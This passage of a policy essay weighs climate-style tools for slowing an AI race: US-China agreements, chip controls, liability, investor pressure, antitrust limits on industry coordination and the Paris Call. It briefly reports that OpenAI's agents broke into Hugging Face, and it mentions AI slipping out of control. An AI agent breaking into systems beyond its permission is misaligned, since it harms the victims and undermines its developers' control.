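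In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Abiri notes that the ban's supporters warned of losing the AI race to China. But the ban would also have blocked state rules that have little to do with that race, such as those on hiring software. Bush's policy on American power plants likewise had little to do with China.

Some evidence points the other way. When Brown's colleague at Axios asked Bessent in October about executives who fear losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." The two governments have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements are useful, but neither requires a country to give up much. Barrett's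 theory predicts that such agreements are the easiest to reach.

The administration therefore seems to be using China's refusal to justify a policy it already preferred, and might not change that policy if China agreed. Bessent may still be right about China, because a pause would leave it in second place. If the United States proposed a specific limit, with inspections in both countries, it would test whether both governments are willing to accept one.

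### Chips as a trade penalty

Nordhaus's climate club makes it expensive to stay out. An AI club could withhold from non-members the specialised chips that developers need in huge numbers to train the most capable models. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

A club penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, ends for any country that joins the agreement. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but these restrictions apply whether China races or holds back. They therefore give it no reason to hold back and a strong reason to make its own chips.

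Washington could offer chips in return for limits it can check. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests. But chips would help China race if it broke its promise, whereas exemption from a tariff doesn't increase a country's capacity to burn coal. The United States could reduce this risk by renting China computing power in data centres that Washington can shut off. The two governments have struggled even with ordinary chip sales. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that their May talks ended with nothing signed, and that chips already licensed for China still hadn't shipped in September.

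Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. In July 2026, China launched an AI cooperation body with 29 countries. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries raised a similar complaint about the European carbon charge at Antalya.

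The hardest problem is that the United States, which has the most power to enforce such a club, is also in the lead. Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so together they could threaten to cut off the United States, but they almost certainly won't because both rely on American military protection.

### Paying those who hold back

The ozone fund worked because rich countries could pay poorer ones a modest sum to switch to substitutes. In the second table, each country would have to be paid more than 11 to hold back. No outsider has an obvious reason to pay that much, and the two countries can't both gain by paying each other.

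They could instead agree to share the prize. If the leader had to hand over 5 of its 10, it would end up with 5 and the other country would lose only 5. Racing would then leave a country better off by 6, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. The difficulty is making the winner share. Rich countries were late even with the climate finance they had promised, and it would be much harder to make a country with a decisive military advantage keep its promise.

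According to Resources, OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a public fund that would invest some of AI's profits for citizens, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. A national fund would be fairer than leaving the profits to shareholders, but it could make a slowdown harder. Alaskans receive a yearly payment from their fund, and voters who received a similar payment from AI profits would have a reason to oppose limits on AI.

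### Making developers liable

Lawsuits could work better against AI companies than they have against oil companies, because harm from AI can be easier to trace to one company. Callahan and Mankin needed thousands of climate simulations to connect Chevron to a heatwave. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the break-in could be attributed to OpenAI without estimating its share.

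In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat unchecked AI as an externality. Companies that use AI agents without verifying the agents' work keep the gains, while everyone shares the risk. They recommend liability rules that make companies bear very large losses, even unlikely ones.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $50 million by releasing an agent without thorough checks, and there is a 1 percent chance that the agent does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would do the checks. But if the company is worth only $3 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $30 million and it still gains by skipping the checks.

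Compulsory liability insurance would help, because the insurer would charge for the full risk or refuse to cover it. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed most of the economy, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore best suited to medium-sized disasters. It could still reduce the risk of the largest disasters if the same carelessness causes both kinds. It would do little about Chinese developers, whom American courts can't easily force to pay.

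### Investors and other asset owners

Divestment barely hurt fossil fuel companies, but coal companies did suffer when banks stopped lending to them. AI companies may also be vulnerable if investors refuse them new money. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and most major AI developers aren't yet profitable. But Google can pay for much of its own construction, so an investor boycott would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more.

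Neighbours have had more visible success than investors. Resources cites a report that local opposition had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of American data centre projects, though some of these may go ahead later or elsewhere.

Green also wants to strengthen the owners who gain from climate policy, such as those of solar companies. The closest equivalents for AI may be companies that test models, verify agents' work or insure against their mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect such services to become more valuable as AI output gets cheaper. Their owners could lobby for mandatory checks. But they would profit from more AI as well as from safer AI, so they would be unlikely to support a pause.

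### Companies that ask for rules

Many AI companies say they want regulation. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept it in theory but oppose specific proposals. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores made the same accusation in September, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

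A company could reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws. But fear of falling behind is a poor reason to oppose audits, just as it was a poor reason to oppose the European rules, because rivals would be audited too. The companies also differ on regulation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though these requirements are much less burdensome than an audit.

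OpenAI has shown that it can slow down alone. It paused some of its development after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed down before and would again. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma wouldn't slow down alone. But short pauses after an accident may simply be good business, and they don't show that OpenAI would accept a long one.

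An agreement between the companies could also be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early step toward that agreement.

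The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for rules. The Staffordshire potters did this when they asked Parliament to restrict child labour. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding deal, but a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Several of the world's largest insurers left a net-zero alliance in 2023 after Republican state officials suggested it might violate antitrust law.

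Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks or at least permit them. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that let companies share safety research and incident reports, but not agree on release dates, would be easier to defend, though it would leave the race mostly intact.

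### The Paris Call and the UN

Governments can act before the United States and China do. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

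The Paris Call resembles the weaker climate initiatives, which had neither a measurable target nor an incentive to meet it. The missing signatures may matter more than they would for climate. Six countries can slightly reduce warming by cutting their own emissions, but one careless AI developer elsewhere could cause a catastrophe that reaches all six, however carefully they build AI themselves.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The timetable is ambitious, but governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about 17 months, partly by leaving out binding emissions cuts. Chatham House fears that the UN's search for consensus will produce a similarly weak result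 on AI. Trump had already told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Ostrom's approach may still help with parts of the problem. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her eight principles to shared data, computing power and models, including cooperatives whose members control their own data. These arrangements could spread AI's benefits and reduce the power of a few companies. But they are mainly meant to share AI, not restrain it, and a freely shared model can help a careless developer catch up. Smaller groups could do more about the race by developing tests and reporting rules for others to copy, as Germany copied Aachen's payments for solar power.

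### Where the comparison misleads

Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than climate change, because countries also built them to gain an advantage over one another. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that AI lacks some of the conditions that made nuclear agreements possible. Earthquake sensors can detect a nuclear test, and a country that suffers a nuclear attack may be able to strike back, but a country that falls far behind in AI might have no comparable way to respond.

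Climate policy also benefits from substitutes. People who give up coal can get the same electricity from solar panels, and DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. An AI company that holds back has nothing equivalent to sell, unless researchers find a way to build AI that is both safer and about as capable.

*Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI safety advocates against writing China off, because many climate campaigners used to see it as an obstacle and it now makes most of the world's solar panels. The warning is sensible, but the example offers less hope for an AI slowdown, which would require China to produce less, whereas it helped the climate by producing more of something it wanted to sell.

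The essay's lesson about adaptation applies better to an AI race. Climate campaigners long neglected adaptation because they thought it meant giving up. Countries can adapt to dangerous AI by protecting power grids, hospitals and banks from cyberattacks. Each country keeps most of the benefit of its own defences, so free-riding is less of an obstacle. Bessent told Axios in October that the United States needed to worry more about "resilience and defense". Protecting these systems would help against criminals with powerful AI, but might do little against an AI that is out of control and more capable than the people defending against it.
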